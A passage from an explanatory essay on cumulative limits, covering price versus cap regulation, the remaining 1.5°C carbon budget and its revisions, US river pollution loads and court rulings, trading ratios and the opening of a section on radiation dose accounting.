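| Always $50 | 30 | 50 | 30 |
| Falls by $4 with each tonne cut | 46 | 50 | 30 |

In the first row, the charge is exactly right and the order is 20 tonnes too strict. In the second, the order is off by 4 tonnes and the charge by 16. If the benefit of cutting one more tonne falls by b dollars with each tonne cut, and the cost rises by c dollars, the charge's error is b/c times the order's error. The charge is therefore better when b is smaller than c, and the order is better when b is larger, which happens when damage rises steeply, as it does near a dangerous concentration of a poison.

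Richard Newell and William Pizer applied this comparison to stock pollutants in 2000. One year's emissions barely change a large stock, so another tonne does almost the same damage whether the year's emissions are high or low. A 10% error in the 43.3 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide projected for 2026 is only about 0.4% of the remaining budget for 2°C. That puts greenhouse gases close to the first row of the table, where a price does better. Ellerman and Sue Wing add that an intensity limit behaves like a price here, so the same argument favours it over an absolute cap.

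This argument is strong against a rigid cap on each year's emissions but weaker against a cap on the total over many years, because errors in the same direction add up. If a charge is too low and emissions are 10% above plan every year, the excess after ten years equals one year's planned emissions. The government can raise the charge, but only if it tracks total emissions and is willing to act.

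A cap that covers many years can also provide much of the flexibility of a price if companies can move allowances between years. Suppose the regulator requires 500 tonnes of cuts over ten years, and the $20 surprise affects only one of them. If companies can choose freely when to cut, the cheapest plan is to cut 32 tonnes in the expensive year and 52 in each of the others. The 32 tonnes is close to the 30 they would have cut that year under the charge, and the ten-year total is still 500.

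This works less well when the expensive year comes first. Holland and colleagues note that companies can usually bank allowances but not borrow them, so they have none saved at the start. Moving allowances between years also doesn't help if costs stay $20 higher for all ten years. Polluters would then have to cut 50 tonnes every year, and the last tonne each year would cost $70. Some economists have proposed a "safety valve" for such cases, which lets polluters exceed the cap by paying a set fee, but the cap then no longer guarantees the total.

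## How the size of a cap is set: the carbon budget

A cap on total carbon dioxide is possible because warming rises almost in proportion to total emissions. In 2009, groups led by Myles Allen, Malte Meinshausen and Damon Matthews each published a paper in *Nature* on this relationship. Matthews's group found it by comparing climate models with past observations. Allen's group estimated that a trillion tonnes of carbon, or about 3,670 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, would most likely cause 2°C of warming at its peak, and that people had already emitted about half of it. Meinshausen's group calculated that emitting 1,000 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide between 2000 and 2049 would give a 25% chance of exceeding 2°C, and that emitting 1,440 billion tonnes would give a 50% chance.

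The timing of emissions matters little because several effects roughly cancel. Each extra tonne in the air traps less heat than the one before. Raising the concentration from 280 to 380 parts per million adds about 30% more heating than raising it from 380 to 480. But the oceans absorb carbon less readily as they take up more of it, so a larger share of each later tonne stays in the air. After a tonne is emitted, the oceans slowly remove some of it, which cools the surface, but they also absorb less heat as they warm, which pushes the surface temperature back up.

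So if the world emits 1,000 billion tonnes, it warms by about the same amount whether the emissions take ten years or twenty-five. Emitting faster is still more harmful in that it gives people and ecosystems less time to adapt.

Scientists call the warming per unit of total emissions the *transient climate response to cumulative emissions of carbon dioxide*, or TCRE. The IPCC's 2021 assessment put it at 0.45°C per 1,000 billion tonnes, with a likely range (at least a two-in-three chance) of 0.27 to 0.63°C. The budget calculation divides by TCRE, so this wide range makes the cap uncertain too.

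### The formula and its terms

If carbon dioxide were the only influence on temperature, the remaining budget would be the warming still allowed, divided by TCRE. The full calculation has a few more terms:

remaining budget = (limit − warming so far − future warming from other emissions − warming after emissions stop) / TCRE − recent emissions − unmodelled feedbacks

The table shows the values that Forster and colleagues used in the 2026 edition of their climate indicators.

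| Term | Value |
|---|---|
| Temperature limit | 1.5°C |
| Human-caused warming, average for 2016–2025 | 1.24°C |
| Future warming from other emissions | 0.10°C |
| Warming after carbon dioxide emissions stop | 0°C |
| TCRE | 0.45°C per 1,000 billion tonnes |
| Emissions from the middle of that decade to the end of 2025 | 213 billion tonnes |
| Unmodelled feedbacks | 7 billion tonnes |

The first four terms leave 0.16°C of allowed warming. Dividing by TCRE gives about 356 billion tonnes, and subtracting 213 billion and 7 billion leaves 136 billion. Forster and colleagues' published figure is 130 billion. The inputs in the table are rounded, and changing any of the temperatures by 0.01°C moves the answer by 22 billion tonnes, or about half a year of emissions.

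The warming limit is a political choice. In the Paris Agreement of 2015, countries agreed to hold warming well below 2°C and to try to limit it to 1.5°C.

**Warming so far** is hard to estimate because scientists have to separate human influence from natural swings such as El Niño. They use a ten-year average, which represents the middle of the decade, and then subtract from the budget what people have emitted since that midpoint. Forster and colleagues give a range of 1.0 to 1.5°C around their central estimate of 1.24°C. If the true figure were 1.5°C and nothing else in the formula changed, the world would already have exceeded its budget by more than 400 billion tonnes.

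**Future warming from other emissions** covers methane, nitrous oxide and aerosols, which are fine particles in the air. Many aerosols cool the planet by reflecting sunlight, so cleaning up the air removes some of that cooling. The 0.10°C figure is based on the world cutting methane by about 50%, nitrous oxide by about 20% and sulphur dioxide, which forms aerosols, by about 80% between 2020 and 2050. The budget could be around 200 billion tonnes higher or lower, depending on how well those cuts go. The carbon dioxide budget therefore depends on how much farmers and gas companies cut methane, and if they fall far enough short, the whole 130 billion tonnes could be used up.

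Climate scientists call the warming that occurs after emissions stop the zero emissions commitment. Their central estimate is zero because the cooling and warming effects in the oceans roughly cancel. The IPCC put the uncertainty at about 0.2°C either way, equivalent to more than 400 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide.

**Unmodelled feedbacks** are natural responses that the other terms leave out, such as carbon escaping from thawing permafrost.

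### How the estimate moves

The IPCC's 2021 assessment gave a budget of 500 billion tonnes for an even chance of staying below 1.5°C, counted from the start of 2020. Forster and colleagues' figure for the start of 2026 is 370 billion lower. People emitted about 250 billion tonnes in between, so roughly a third of the drop came from changes in the science. The biggest was a new estimate of how much warming will appear as aerosols decline, which took off around 100 billion tonnes. Unexpectedly high temperatures in recent years took off a few tens of billions more, and an updated set of emissions scenarios about 10 billion. (These figures are approximate and add up to slightly more than the total.)

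The latest revision, by contrast, increased the budget enough to offset a year of emissions. In June 2025, *Scientists find three years left of remaining carbon budget for 1.5°C* (2025), from Indicators of Global Climate Change (IGCC), the project that includes Forster and colleagues' annual paper, put the budget at 130 billion tonnes from the beginning of that year. A year later the estimate was still 130 billion, although people had emitted about 42 billion tonnes in the meantime.

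Climate Change Tracker's *Current Remaining Carbon Budget and Trajectory* explains that human-caused warming had risen less than scientists expected, which largely offset the year's emissions. Such a small shortfall can have this effect because the formula subtracts only the last five years of emissions. When the ten-year window moves forward, one year's emissions drop out of that sum and another year's enter, so the sum hardly changes. A year of emissions therefore reduces the budget mainly by raising the measured temperature. For the budget to fall by 42 billion tonnes, the formula's temperature terms have to use up another 0.019°C. The published averages, 1.22°C one year and 1.24°C the next, are too coarse to reproduce the offset exactly.

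It helps to write the year out as an account.

| | Billion tonnes |
|---|---|
| Budget at the start of 2025, as estimated then | 130 |
| Emissions during 2025 | −42 |
| Revision of the estimate | about +42 |
| Budget at the start of 2026 | 130 |

The revision means that, as far as scientists can now tell, the budget at the start of 2025 was about 172 billion tonnes. That year's emissions still used up part of it, but someone who saw only the two published totals would not know that. If governments had promised to emit only 30 billion tonnes in 2025, they would have exceeded their limit by 12 billion, and the new total would still have been 130 billion.

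Any cap calculated from a model can hide overspending in this way. Its maintainer should publish the spending and the revisions separately, so that no one can use a favourable revision to excuse a broken promise. Recalculating the cap is still worthwhile, because a regulator who never updated it would keep enforcing a number known to be wrong.

### Why other estimates differ

*Global Carbon Budget 2025* (Friedlingstein, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) put the remaining budget for 1.5°C at 170 billion tonnes from January 2026, 40 billion more than Forster and colleagues' figure for the same date. The paper's figure is higher because it averages two older estimates, after subtracting later emissions from each. Emissions since 2020 had reduced the IPCC's 500 billion tonnes to 250 billion, and a further year of emissions had reduced the 2025 IGCC estimate from 130 billion to 90 billion.

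The 90 billion is what remained of the 2025 estimate before the favourable revision. Friedlingstein and colleagues point out that their two starting estimates overlap once all the uncertainties are included. Still, the average gives half its weight to the IPCC's older treatment of aerosols, so Forster and colleagues' 130 billion is probably the better guide if the newer treatment is right. Averaging does make the published figure vary less from year to year.

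The 150 billion tonnes quoted earlier comes from the next edition, published in November 2026. It is only 20 billion less than the year before, although projected emissions for 2026 were 43.3 billion. The same averaging method would explain the small drop. Subtracting 2026's emissions from the IPCC-based figure leaves 207 billion, and subtracting them from Forster and colleagues' new estimate of 130 billion leaves 87 billion. The average is 147 billion, which rounds to 150.

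Scientists also revise the record of past emissions. Carbon Brief's *Fossil-fuel CO2 emissions set to dip in 2026* (2026) reports that the same edition raised its estimates of past fossil emissions by about 0.3 billion tonnes a year, largely because cement seems to reabsorb less carbon dioxide than researchers had thought. *Global Carbon Budget 2026* puts total emissions in 2025 at 42.8 billion tonnes, give or take 3.2 billion. Most of that uncertainty comes from deforestation and other changes in land use. Even so, estimates of emissions are far more certain than estimates of the carbon budget.

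### Choosing the odds

The budget of 130 billion tonnes gives only an even chance of staying below 1.5°C. For an 83% chance, the budget at the start of 2026 was 30 billion tonnes, according to Climate Change Tracker. The formula gives nearly the same answer with TCRE at the top of its likely range. Dividing 0.16°C by 0.63 instead of 0.45 gives 254 billion tonnes, and subtracting 220 billion leaves 34 billion.

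At the emissions projected for 2026, 30 billion tonnes lasts a little over eight months. By that standard, the world used up its budget in about September 2026, while by the even-chance standard it still had more than two years left. Both estimates use the same science and the same emissions. A government's choice between them depends on how bad it thinks exceeding 1.5°C would be.

The table compares how several changes affect the 1.5°C budget. The last row uses Friedlingstein and colleagues' budgets of 170 billion tonnes for 1.5°C and 525 billion for 1.7°C.

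| Change | Effect, billion tonnes |
|---|---|
| One more year of emissions at the 2025 level | −42 |
| Warming so far turns out 0.01°C higher | −22 |
| An 83% chance instead of 50% | −100 |
| Cuts in other emissions go much better or worse than assumed | about +200 or −200 |
| A limit of 1.7°C instead of 1.5°C | +355 |

Raising the chance of staying within a temperature limit from 50% to 83% shrinks the carbon budget by more than two years of emissions. This reduction works like the margin of safety in a total maximum daily load (TMDL). A published cap is therefore incomplete without the probability it assumes, because a government could more than triple its allowance just by accepting a greater risk of exceeding the limit.

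The percentages also cover only the uncertainty in TCRE, and leave out the uncertainty in warming after emissions stop and in the effects of other gases. When Forster and colleagues included these and allowed for feedbacks that the models may underrepresent, some of the budgets for a high chance of staying within a low temperature limit became negative. In those cases the world would pass the limit even if all carbon dioxide emissions stopped today.

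Annual emissions still matter. Revisions can raise or lower the remaining budget, but emissions at today's rate always shrink it. Five more years at that rate would use about 210 billion tonnes, more than the entire even-chance budget.

### When the budget runs out

The odds of staying below 1.5°C fall gradually with every tonne emitted, and they drop below 50% once the even-chance budget is used up. At current emissions the budget would run out in 2029, while Forster and colleagues expect human-caused warming to reach 1.5°C around 2030. The two dates can differ because other gases also affect the temperature and because some warming may arrive late.

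No plausible path of emissions cuts would now stay within the remaining 1.5°C budget of 130 billion tonnes. If emissions fell in a straight line from 42 billion tonnes a year to zero, the total would be half of 42 billion times the number of years. Emissions would therefore have to reach zero in just over six years, by early 2032, to stay within the budget. The Global Carbon Project calculates that even net zero in 2040 would exceed the 1.5°C budget unless people then removed more carbon dioxide than they emitted. Net zero in 2050 would mean about 520 billion tonnes in total, which just fits the budget for 1.7°C.

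Climate scientists use the word *overshoot* for a period in which warming exceeds a limit before falling back below it. Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) described overshoot of 1.5°C as "imminent and unavoidable". In UNEP's lowest scenario, warming peaks at about 1.7 to 1.8°C in the middle of the century. Keeping to that scenario would require cutting global greenhouse gas emissions by 18% by 2030 and 45% by 2035. Countries' current pledges, even if fully met, would cut them by only 5–8% by 2030 and 11–15% by 2035.

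Climate Analytics' *Way back from climate overshoot is clear, feasible and necessary* argues that governments could still limit peak warming to 1.7°C and then bring it back below 1.5°C, mainly by phasing out fossil fuels quickly and cutting methane deeply. Climate Action Tracker's *Warming Projections Global Update* (2026) projects 2.7°C of warming in 2100 under current policies, and 1.9°C even if governments meet every target they have announced, including net zero.

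TCRE can be used to estimate roughly how much carbon dioxide people would have to remove to bring the temperature back down to 1.5°C. By removal alone, it would take about 440 billion tonnes from 1.7°C and about 670 billion from 1.8°C. People currently remove about 2.2 billion tonnes a year, almost all of it by planting trees and letting forests regrow, according to the Global Carbon Project's *The Global Carbon Budget* (2025). At that rate, lowering the temperature would take between 200 and 300 years, and it could begin only once people had stopped adding carbon dioxide faster than they removed it. The Global Carbon Project estimates that newer methods, such as machines that filter carbon dioxide from the air, currently offset less than 30 minutes of fossil emissions each year. Deep cuts in methane would reduce the amount of carbon dioxide to remove, since methane's warming fades when methane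 emissions fall.

These estimates also assume that removing a tonne cools the planet as much as emitting a tonne warms it. Forster and colleagues say this is probably true if the world goes slightly over budget, but in some models it holds less well for a large overshoot. Removal also wouldn't undo all the damage done in the meantime, such as deaths in heatwaves.

Overshoot therefore resembles borrowing, but nobody has committed to removing the excess carbon later. The people who emit it are mostly not the ones who would have to pay for its removal decades later.

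### A total that nobody enforces

No world body can stop emissions when the budget runs out. Under the Paris Agreement, each country writes its own pledge, called a nationally determined contribution, and is supposed to update it every five years. No rule requires the pledges to keep total emissions within the carbon budget. Countries review their collective progress in a "global stocktake". In the first, in 2023, they concluded that they were not doing enough. The next is due in 2028. Climate Change Tracker estimates that the budget for an 83% chance will run out about two years before then.

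Some countries limit their emissions by law, as Britain does with its national carbon budgets, but each law covers only that country's share. If one country emits more than it pledged, no other country has to emit less.

An enforcer would also need countries to count emissions the same way as the scientists who calculate the budget, and they don't. National reports for 2023 add up to 45.7 billion tonnes of greenhouse gases in carbon dioxide equivalent, while Forster and colleagues' main estimate is 56.3 billion. Most of the gap comes from forests. Trees grow faster when the air contains more carbon dioxide, and many countries count this extra growth on land they manage as a removal. Scientists treat it as part of the natural uptake of carbon, which TCRE already reflects. Subtracting it from a country's emissions as well would count it twice.

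Over the past decade, this and smaller differences in how countries count land use came to about 8.9 billion tonnes a year. If every country reached net zero by its own accounts and the gap stayed the same, the world could still emit close to 9 billion tonnes a year by the scientists' count. That would use up another 130 billion tonnes about every 15 years.

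## How a cap is divided among sources and days: pollutant loads in rivers

The Clean Water Act requires US states to divide the pollutant load allowed in a polluted river or lake among its sources, and some of the shares are legally binding. By contrast, no authority divides the global carbon budget among the people who use it.

A state decides what each body of water is for, such as drinking, swimming or supporting fish, and sets criteria the water must meet for that use, such as a minimum amount of dissolved oxygen. The use and the criteria together make up the water quality standard. Anyone who discharges through a pipe needs a permit, with limits that reflect what treatment technology can achieve. The state lists the waters where those limits aren't enough to meet the standard, ranks them by priority, and calculates a total maximum daily load (TMDL) for each pollutant responsible.

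According to Malinsky's *Balancing the Pollution Budget After Friends of the Earth v. EPA* (2007), states mostly neglected this duty until environmental groups began suing in the early 1990s. By November 2006 there were more than 20,000 TMDLs, most of them only a few years old. EPA counted about 65,000 other causes of pollution that still needed a TMDL.

### The equation

TMDL = shares for permitted point sources + shares for diffuse sources and natural background + margin of safety

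Suppose 100,000 cubic metres of water flow down a stream each day, and the standard allows 0.05 grams of phosphorus per cubic metre. The stream can then take 5,000 grams, or 5 kilograms, a day. The state reserves 10% as a margin of safety and divides the rest.

| Source | Phosphorus now, kg a day | Share under the TMDL, kg a day |
|---|---|---|
| Sewage works | 3.0 | 1.5 |
| Factory | 1.0 | 0.5 |
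| Farms | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| Natural background | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Margin of safety | – | 0.5 |
| Total | 8.5 | 5.0 |

Here the state has told every source to cut its load by half. The equation fixes only the total, so the state could instead have asked for larger cuts from the sources that can make them most cheaply, or from those that pollute most.

If the sewage works and the factory meet their shares but the farms change nothing, the stream receives 6.5 kilograms of phosphorus a day, 30% too much. The farms and the natural background alone account for all 4.5 kilograms that the state had to divide, so without cuts from the farms, the sewage works and the factory would have to stop discharging phosphorus altogether to meet the target.

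### How large a margin?

The Act requires a margin of safety to cover "any lack of knowledge" about how discharges affect the water, but it doesn't specify its size. New York had to choose a margin in the 1990s, when it set phosphorus loads for eight reservoirs that supply drinking water to New York City. Phosphorus feeds algae, which can spoil the water. For each reservoir, the state estimated the most phosphorus the water could take in a year without excessive algae, and set the TMDL at 90% of that amount.

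The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group, sued EPA for approving these loads. It argued that no scientific method supported 10% over any other figure. EPA agreed that it had no standard method and said it had relied on professional judgement. The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York and two neighbouring states, accepted that reliance in *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Muszynski* (2001). The judges admitted that this left EPA "an uncomfortable degree of discretion", but reasoned that if EPA had to prove each margin exactly right, it could not act on a danger that was clear but hard to measure.

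The 10% margin does look thin. New York accepted its computer model if the predicted phosphorus concentrations came within 20% of the measured ones, which is twice the margin. (It used the model mainly to divide the load among sources, so the two percentages aren't directly comparable.) The margin also covered only errors in the load, and the standard itself was open to doubt. The state's limit of 20 micrograms of phosphorus per litre was based on surveys asking people how a lake looked and whether they would want to use it for recreation. New York conceded that drinking water might need a stricter limit, although its figure was already below the 25 micrograms that EPA recommended. If the right limit had been 15, the reservoirs' allowable load would have been about 25% lower, a larger difference than the 10% margin could cover.

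Unlike a carbon budget, New York's margin came with no stated probability, so nobody could work out how much protection it bought.

### Why permits bind pipes but not most farms

The Clean Water Act requires permits only for point sources, which it defines as distinct channels such as pipes and ditches. Large livestock operations count as point sources, but the Act exempts rainwater that runs off fields, so most farms don't need a permit.

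Part of the reason is that runoff is hard to measure. An inspector can put a meter in a pipe, but rain washes phosphorus off a field along its whole edge, in amounts that depend on the weather, the soil and when the farmer last spread manure. Malinsky describes agriculture as the country's largest water polluter and blames slow progress on a lack of money and political will, as well as the large amount of data required.

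Some TMDLs have still reduced farm pollution. Malinsky reports that one on the Lower Yakima River, in Washington State, cut the sediment coming off eroding farmland from 280 tons to 65. In Idaho's Cascade Reservoir, average phosphorus concentrations fell by more than half in the seven years after the state set a TMDL.

A state can therefore reasonably count on some cuts from farms, but it has to decide how much to expect. If it expects too much, it will give the sewage works a permit that allows too much pollution, and the river will fail its standard even though the works obeys the law. In its guidance, EPA asks for "reasonable assurance" that the farm cuts will happen before a state relaxes a point source's limit because of them.

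### Two courts and the word "daily"

New York had set its phosphorus loads per year, and NRDC argued that a total maximum *daily* load must be daily. The Second Circuit disagreed. It reasoned that some poisons harm a river almost at once and may need a daily limit, but phosphorus causes harm over months. Congress had written one rule for many kinds of pollutants, so requiring the same period for all of them would be absurd. But the judges told EPA to explain why it had chosen a year. Phosphorus levels change with the seasons, and what enters a reservoir in one season can feed algae in another, so a seasonal limit might have worked better.

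Five years later, the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., reached the opposite conclusion about the Anacostia, a badly polluted river that runs through the city. EPA had approved a yearly limit on waste that uses up oxygen as it decays, and a growing-season limit on the particles that cloud the water. The agency argued that the river could tolerate a large discharge on one day if the total for the season or year stayed low. The Department of Justice's November 2006 brief in *District of Columbia Water and Sewer Auth. v. Friends of the Earth* explains the science behind this view. Waste may do no harm on the day it is discharged but can build up and deplete the oxygen later, and cloudy water harms plants by reducing the light they receive over a whole season.

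In *Friends of the Earth v. EPA* (2006), the D.C. Circuit wrote that "daily means daily, nothing else." It reasoned that Congress could have specified seasonal or annual loads if it had wanted them. The court also found that a daily limit did not conflict with the duty to meet the water quality standard, because a state could always set the limit low enough, at zero if necessary. It added that EPA had created much of the problem by declaring in 1978 that all pollutants were suitable for daily loads, and that the agency was free to change that rule. The court was interpreting a statute and did not decide whether daily, seasonal or annual limits were better for the river.

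Lawyers for Friends of the Earth, the environmental group that brought the case, argued that long-term averages allow short peaks of pollution that kill fish and make the water unsafe (Earthjustice, *Court Ruling Calls for Stronger Daily Pollution Limits into Anacostia River*).

Suppose a river carries 100,000 cubic metres of water a day, with 8 grams of oxygen in each cubic metre, or 800 kilograms in total. The fish need 5 grams per cubic metre, so waste can safely use up 300 kilograms of oxygen a day. The annual limit allows waste that would use up 36,500 kilograms, an average of 100 a day. On 364 days of the year, the city's sewers release enough waste to use up 50 kilograms of oxygen. On the remaining day they overflow and release enough to use up 1,000.

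The city's total for the year is 19,200 kilograms, just over half of what the limit allows. But on the day of the overflow, the waste could use up all 800 kilograms of oxygen in the water. In a real river, the oxygen would fall less and more slowly, because bacteria take days to break down the waste, the air replaces some of the oxygen, and a storm adds water. Fish can still suffocate long before the oxygen reaches zero.

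A daily limit of 300 kilograms would forbid the overflow. On its own, however, it would let the city release 300 kilograms' worth every day, or 109,500 a year, three times the annual limit. Some of that waste could settle on the riverbed and use up oxygen the following summer, so the river needs an annual limit as well as a daily one.

### EPA's answer: daily figures with longer ones beside them

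In November 2006 EPA recommended that every new TMDL include a daily load, even in the states where the Second Circuit's ruling applied. States could add weekly, monthly, seasonal or annual loads to help put the daily one into practice. (A rule for an AI system can combine several windows in the same way.)

EPA also said that the daily limit could vary with the season or the river's flow. If heavy rain raised the flow of the stream in the phosphorus example to 400,000 cubic metres a day, its allowed load for that day could rise from 5 kilograms to 20 without the concentration exceeding the standard. A variable limit makes sense for a pollutant whose harm depends on its concentration. It offers less protection to a lake downstream where phosphorus accumulates, since the lake receives all 20 kilograms.

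Not every permit had to use daily limits, either. EPA's rules required daily maximums for some sources that discharge continuously, but provided for weekly and monthly averages at public sewage works. A permit's limits only had to be consistent with the assumptions behind the TMDL. Malinsky objected that EPA had therefore followed the court's ruling "in form only", leaving open much the same loophole for short surges. This is a fair criticism, because a discharger has to obey its permit rather than the TMDL. If a permit sets only a monthly average, a very large discharge on one day may not violate it, even though the TMDL sets a daily load.

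In January 2007 the Supreme Court declined to hear the Anacostia case, so it never settled the disagreement between the two courts.

### The Chesapeake Bay

EPA's largest TMDL covers the Chesapeake Bay and the land that drains into it from six states and Washington, D.C. Nitrogen and phosphorus from sewage, farms and city streets feed algae in the Bay. As the algae decay, they use up oxygen, leaving summer "dead zones" where few animals can live. Sediment clouds the water and keeps light from underwater grasses.

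In December 2010 EPA limited the yearly load to 185.9 million pounds of nitrogen (a cut of about 25%), 12.5 million pounds of phosphorus (about 24%) and 6.45 billion pounds of sediment (about 20%). EPA also published daily figures, but most of the work has followed the annual ones.

The table shows how EPA first divided the loads, in millions of pounds a year.

| | Nitrogen | Phosphorus | Sediment |
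|---|---|---|---|
| Pennsylvania | 73.9 | 2.9 | 1,984 |
| Virginia | 53.4 | 5.4 | 2,579 |
| Maryland | 39.1 | 2.7 | 1,218 |
| New York | 8.8 | 0.6 | 293 |
| West Virginia | 5.4 | 0.6 | 311 |
| Delaware | 3.0 | 0.3 | 58 |
| Washington, D.C. | 2.3 | 0.1 | 11 |

EPA asked for the deepest cuts from the areas whose pollution did the most harm to the Bay. A pound of nitrogen does more harm if most of it reaches the Bay and if it arrives where oxygen is already low. Each state then wrote a plan that divided its share among sewage works, farms, towns and other sources. The American Farm Bureau Federation, a farmers' group, sued, arguing that the Act allowed EPA to set a total but not to divide it among types of source. A federal appeals court rejected this argument in 2015.

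Pennsylvania received the largest share of the nitrogen cap but has no shoreline on Chesapeake Bay, so its residents would pay for much of the cleanup and see little of the benefit. In 2020 Maryland, Virginia, Delaware and Washington, D.C., sued EPA for not doing enough about weak plans from Pennsylvania and New York. They settled in 2023, and EPA promised to look more closely at Pennsylvania's pollution, especially from farms.

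The states were supposed to have all the necessary pollution controls in place by 2025. Sewage works, which have binding permits, met their combined target about a decade early. Farms and towns did much less. By 2023 the states had achieved a little over half of the required cut in nitrogen and about two-thirds of the cut in phosphorus. The Moorefield Examiner's *Chesapeake Bay watershed jurisdictions continue working toward nitrogen and phosphorus goals* (2026) reports that, as of 2025, they had met the sediment goal but not the nitrogen and phosphorus goals. They have now missed all three of their nutrient deadlines, in 2000, 2010 and 2025, according to SEJ's *Decades Later, Big Gap Persists For Key Chesapeake Bay Pollution Goals* (2026).

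These progress figures are estimates. Officials count practices, such as planting winter crops to hold the soil, and use a computer model to calculate how much pollution they prevent. The reductions recorded for farms are therefore expected rather than measured. Even when the estimates are right, nitrogen already in the groundwater can keep reaching the Bay for years or decades.

One assumption behind the original division also failed. EPA had expected the reservoir behind the Conowingo Dam, on the Bay's largest river, to keep trapping sediment and nutrients until 2025, but it filled up early. Making up for this meant cutting about 6 million more pounds of nitrogen a year. No state's share included that amount, so the states wrote a separate joint plan for it and then struggled to fund it.

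The Bay has improved despite the missed deadlines. According to the Chesapeake Bay Foundation's *Is the Chesapeake Bay the Best It’s Ever Been?*, it recently scored a C+ on a University of Maryland report card, its best grade in 40 years. So it isn't fair to call the TMDL a failure, though the grade alone doesn't show how much of the improvement the TMDL caused.

In December 2025 the states and the federal government approved a revised agreement that moved the target date to 2040. The federal role has since become less certain. In September 2026 President Trump cancelled the 2009 executive order that had organised the federal cleanup (Willis 2026, *Trump rescinds Obama-era order that overhauled Chesapeake Bay cleanup*). *Chesapeake Bay Restoration Obstructed by Federal Policy Shift, Tribal Withdrawal* (Azhar 2026) described doubts about the partnership's future after that decision and a breakdown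 in relations with seven Virginia tribes. By November, federal environmental regulators were saying they would stay involved (Willis 2026, *After Trump order targeted Chesapeake Bay cleanup, feds say they remain committed*). Cancelling the order did not cancel the TMDL, which EPA issued under the Clean Water Act.

### Trading ratios

Once a state has divided a load, sources can trade their shares. A sewage works that would have to pay $50 to remove a kilogram of nitrogen might prefer to pay a farmer $10 to prevent a kilogram of nitrogen runoff. But preventing a kilogram at the farm may not benefit the river as much as removing one at the sewage works, so regulators set a trading ratio, the number of kilograms the buyer must pay for to offset one of its own.

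The ratio usually has to allow for distance and uncertainty. Suppose the works wants to release 100 kilograms more than its share, and 90% of what it releases reaches the bay. The farm is further upstream, and only 60% of its nitrogen gets that far. To keep 90 kilograms out of the bay, the farm has to cut 150. The regulator then doubles this to 300, because nobody can measure the farm's runoff precisely:

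kilograms to buy = 100 × (0.9 / 0.6) × 2 = 300

The trade costs $3,000, compared with $5,000 for treating the sewage. If the farm's real reduction is only half the estimate, the farm still cuts 150 kilograms and the bay is no worse off. If it is only a third, the bay receives 30 kilograms more than it would without the trade. Doubling the ratio again would guard against that, but the trade would then cost $6,000, so the works would treat its own sewage instead.

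Virginia has used a two-to-one ratio for new or expanding sewage works that buy reductions from farms. New York City set up a pilot programme to let new point sources offset their phosphorus. The National Academies' *Watershed Management for Potable Water Supply* (2000) discusses the programme as one of several tools, all of which are complicated by the difficulty of assessing diffuse pollution.

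Even with a ratio, the regulator has to check that the farm has already met its own share, or it will count the same reduction twice. And the stretch of river just below the sewage works still receives the extra 100 kilograms, so it may need its own limit.

### When a permit sets the result

San Francisco has a treatment plant that handles both sewage and rainwater, and in heavy storms it can release untreated sewage into the Pacific. In 2019 EPA and California added two conditions to its permit. The plant must not contribute to a violation of any water quality standard, and it must not create pollution or a nuisance as state law defines them. These conditions made the city responsible for the state of the ocean without specifying what it had to do.

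In *City and County of San Francisco, California v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2025), the Supreme Court struck down both conditions by a 5–4 vote. The Clean Water Act lets EPA impose any "limitation" needed to meet water quality standards. Justice Alito, writing for the majority, reasoned that a limitation is imposed from outside, whereas these conditions left the city to work out its own rules. He compared EPA to teachers who, when told to meet a state mathematics standard, tell their students to make sure they pass the test.

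The majority also relied on history. Before 1972, federal officials had to work backwards from a dirty river to find who was responsible, which rarely worked. Congress replaced that system with direct limits on each polluter and promised that anyone who follows their permit complies with the Act. Alito argued that this promise would mean little if a city could do everything its permit specified and still face penalties because the water was dirty. In a separate case over another San Francisco plant, the penalties sought came to $10 billion. Where dozens of polluters share a river, the Act offers no way to decide which of them should pay.

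Justice Barrett, joined by three others, dissented from this part of the ruling. She noted that people often set limits by result. A company can give each branch a budget without saying how to spend it, and a doctor can tell a patient to lose 20 pounds without prescribing a diet. If a condition is unfair because a polluter can't tell how to comply, or because others share the river, a court can strike down that condition without banning all such conditions. San Francisco's plant was the only significant source in its part of the ocean. The city had not updated its sewer overflow plan since 1991, so EPA lacked the information to write more precise rules. Barrett warned that without these general conditions, permits would take longer to issue and EPA might have to refuse some.

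The majority replied that EPA could demand the information before issuing a permit. It also left EPA free to require specific practices as well as numerical limits.

Beveridge & Diamond, a law firm that welcomes the ruling, reports in *Water Issues on the Horizon in the Second Half of 2026* (2026) that regulators in California, New England and Washington State have begun removing such conditions from permits. In May 2025, however, a federal court in California held that conditions in existing permits could still be enforced. JD Supra's *Oregon Court of Appeals Confirms Removal of Receiving Water Limits* reports that Oregon's appeals court has allowed the state to drop such conditions despite a rule against weakening permits.

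### From results to actions

The majority's argument is strongest for a river with many polluters. In the phosphorus example, the sewage works can measure its daily discharge and keep it below 1.5 kilograms, but it can't keep the stream below 0.05 grams per cubic metre, because that also depends on the factory and the farms. A limit on an outcome can guide people's decisions only after someone turns it into limits on actions that each of them can observe and control.

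Barrett's example of the branch budget also fits this rule, because the manager is free to choose what to buy but can see how much the branch has spent. San Francisco's case is harder because, although the city had no neighbours to blame, it said it could take months to gather the data that would reveal a violation.

Turning an outcome into separate limits also creates the risk that whoever sets them will make a mistake. If the sewage works, the factory and the farms all keep to their shares and the stream still fails its standard, none of them has broken a rule. The state has to keep testing the water, find the mistake and issue stricter permits, which can take years.

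The company with fifty purchasing agents has the same choice. An agent that sees only its own orders can't keep the company's total exposure below $250,000, so the company would have to give each agent a fixed share or let every agent check a shared ledger before it buys. A fixed share would be $5,000, which would be too small for most orders.

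## How lifetime exposure is accounted for: radiation dose limits

Radiation rules track each worker's dose separately, which avoids most of the trouble that states have in dividing a river's pollution load among polluters. Regulators instead have to decide how to add up different kinds of exposure and how long a past dose should count.

### What a rem measures

Physicists measure absorbed radiation in grays, where one gray is one joule of energy per kilogram of tissue. But the same energy can do very different amounts of harm, so regulators weight it twice. They first multiply by a weight for the kind of radiation, which is 1 for gamma rays and 20 for alpha particles. Alpha particles get a higher weight because they do dense damage along a short path. Regulators then multiply by a weight for each organ, which reflects its share of the total risk when the whole body is exposed evenly. US rules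 give the lungs 0.12 and the thyroid 0.03, and the weights for the whole body add up to 1.

dose to an organ = sum over kinds of radiation of (radiation weight × absorbed energy per kilogram)

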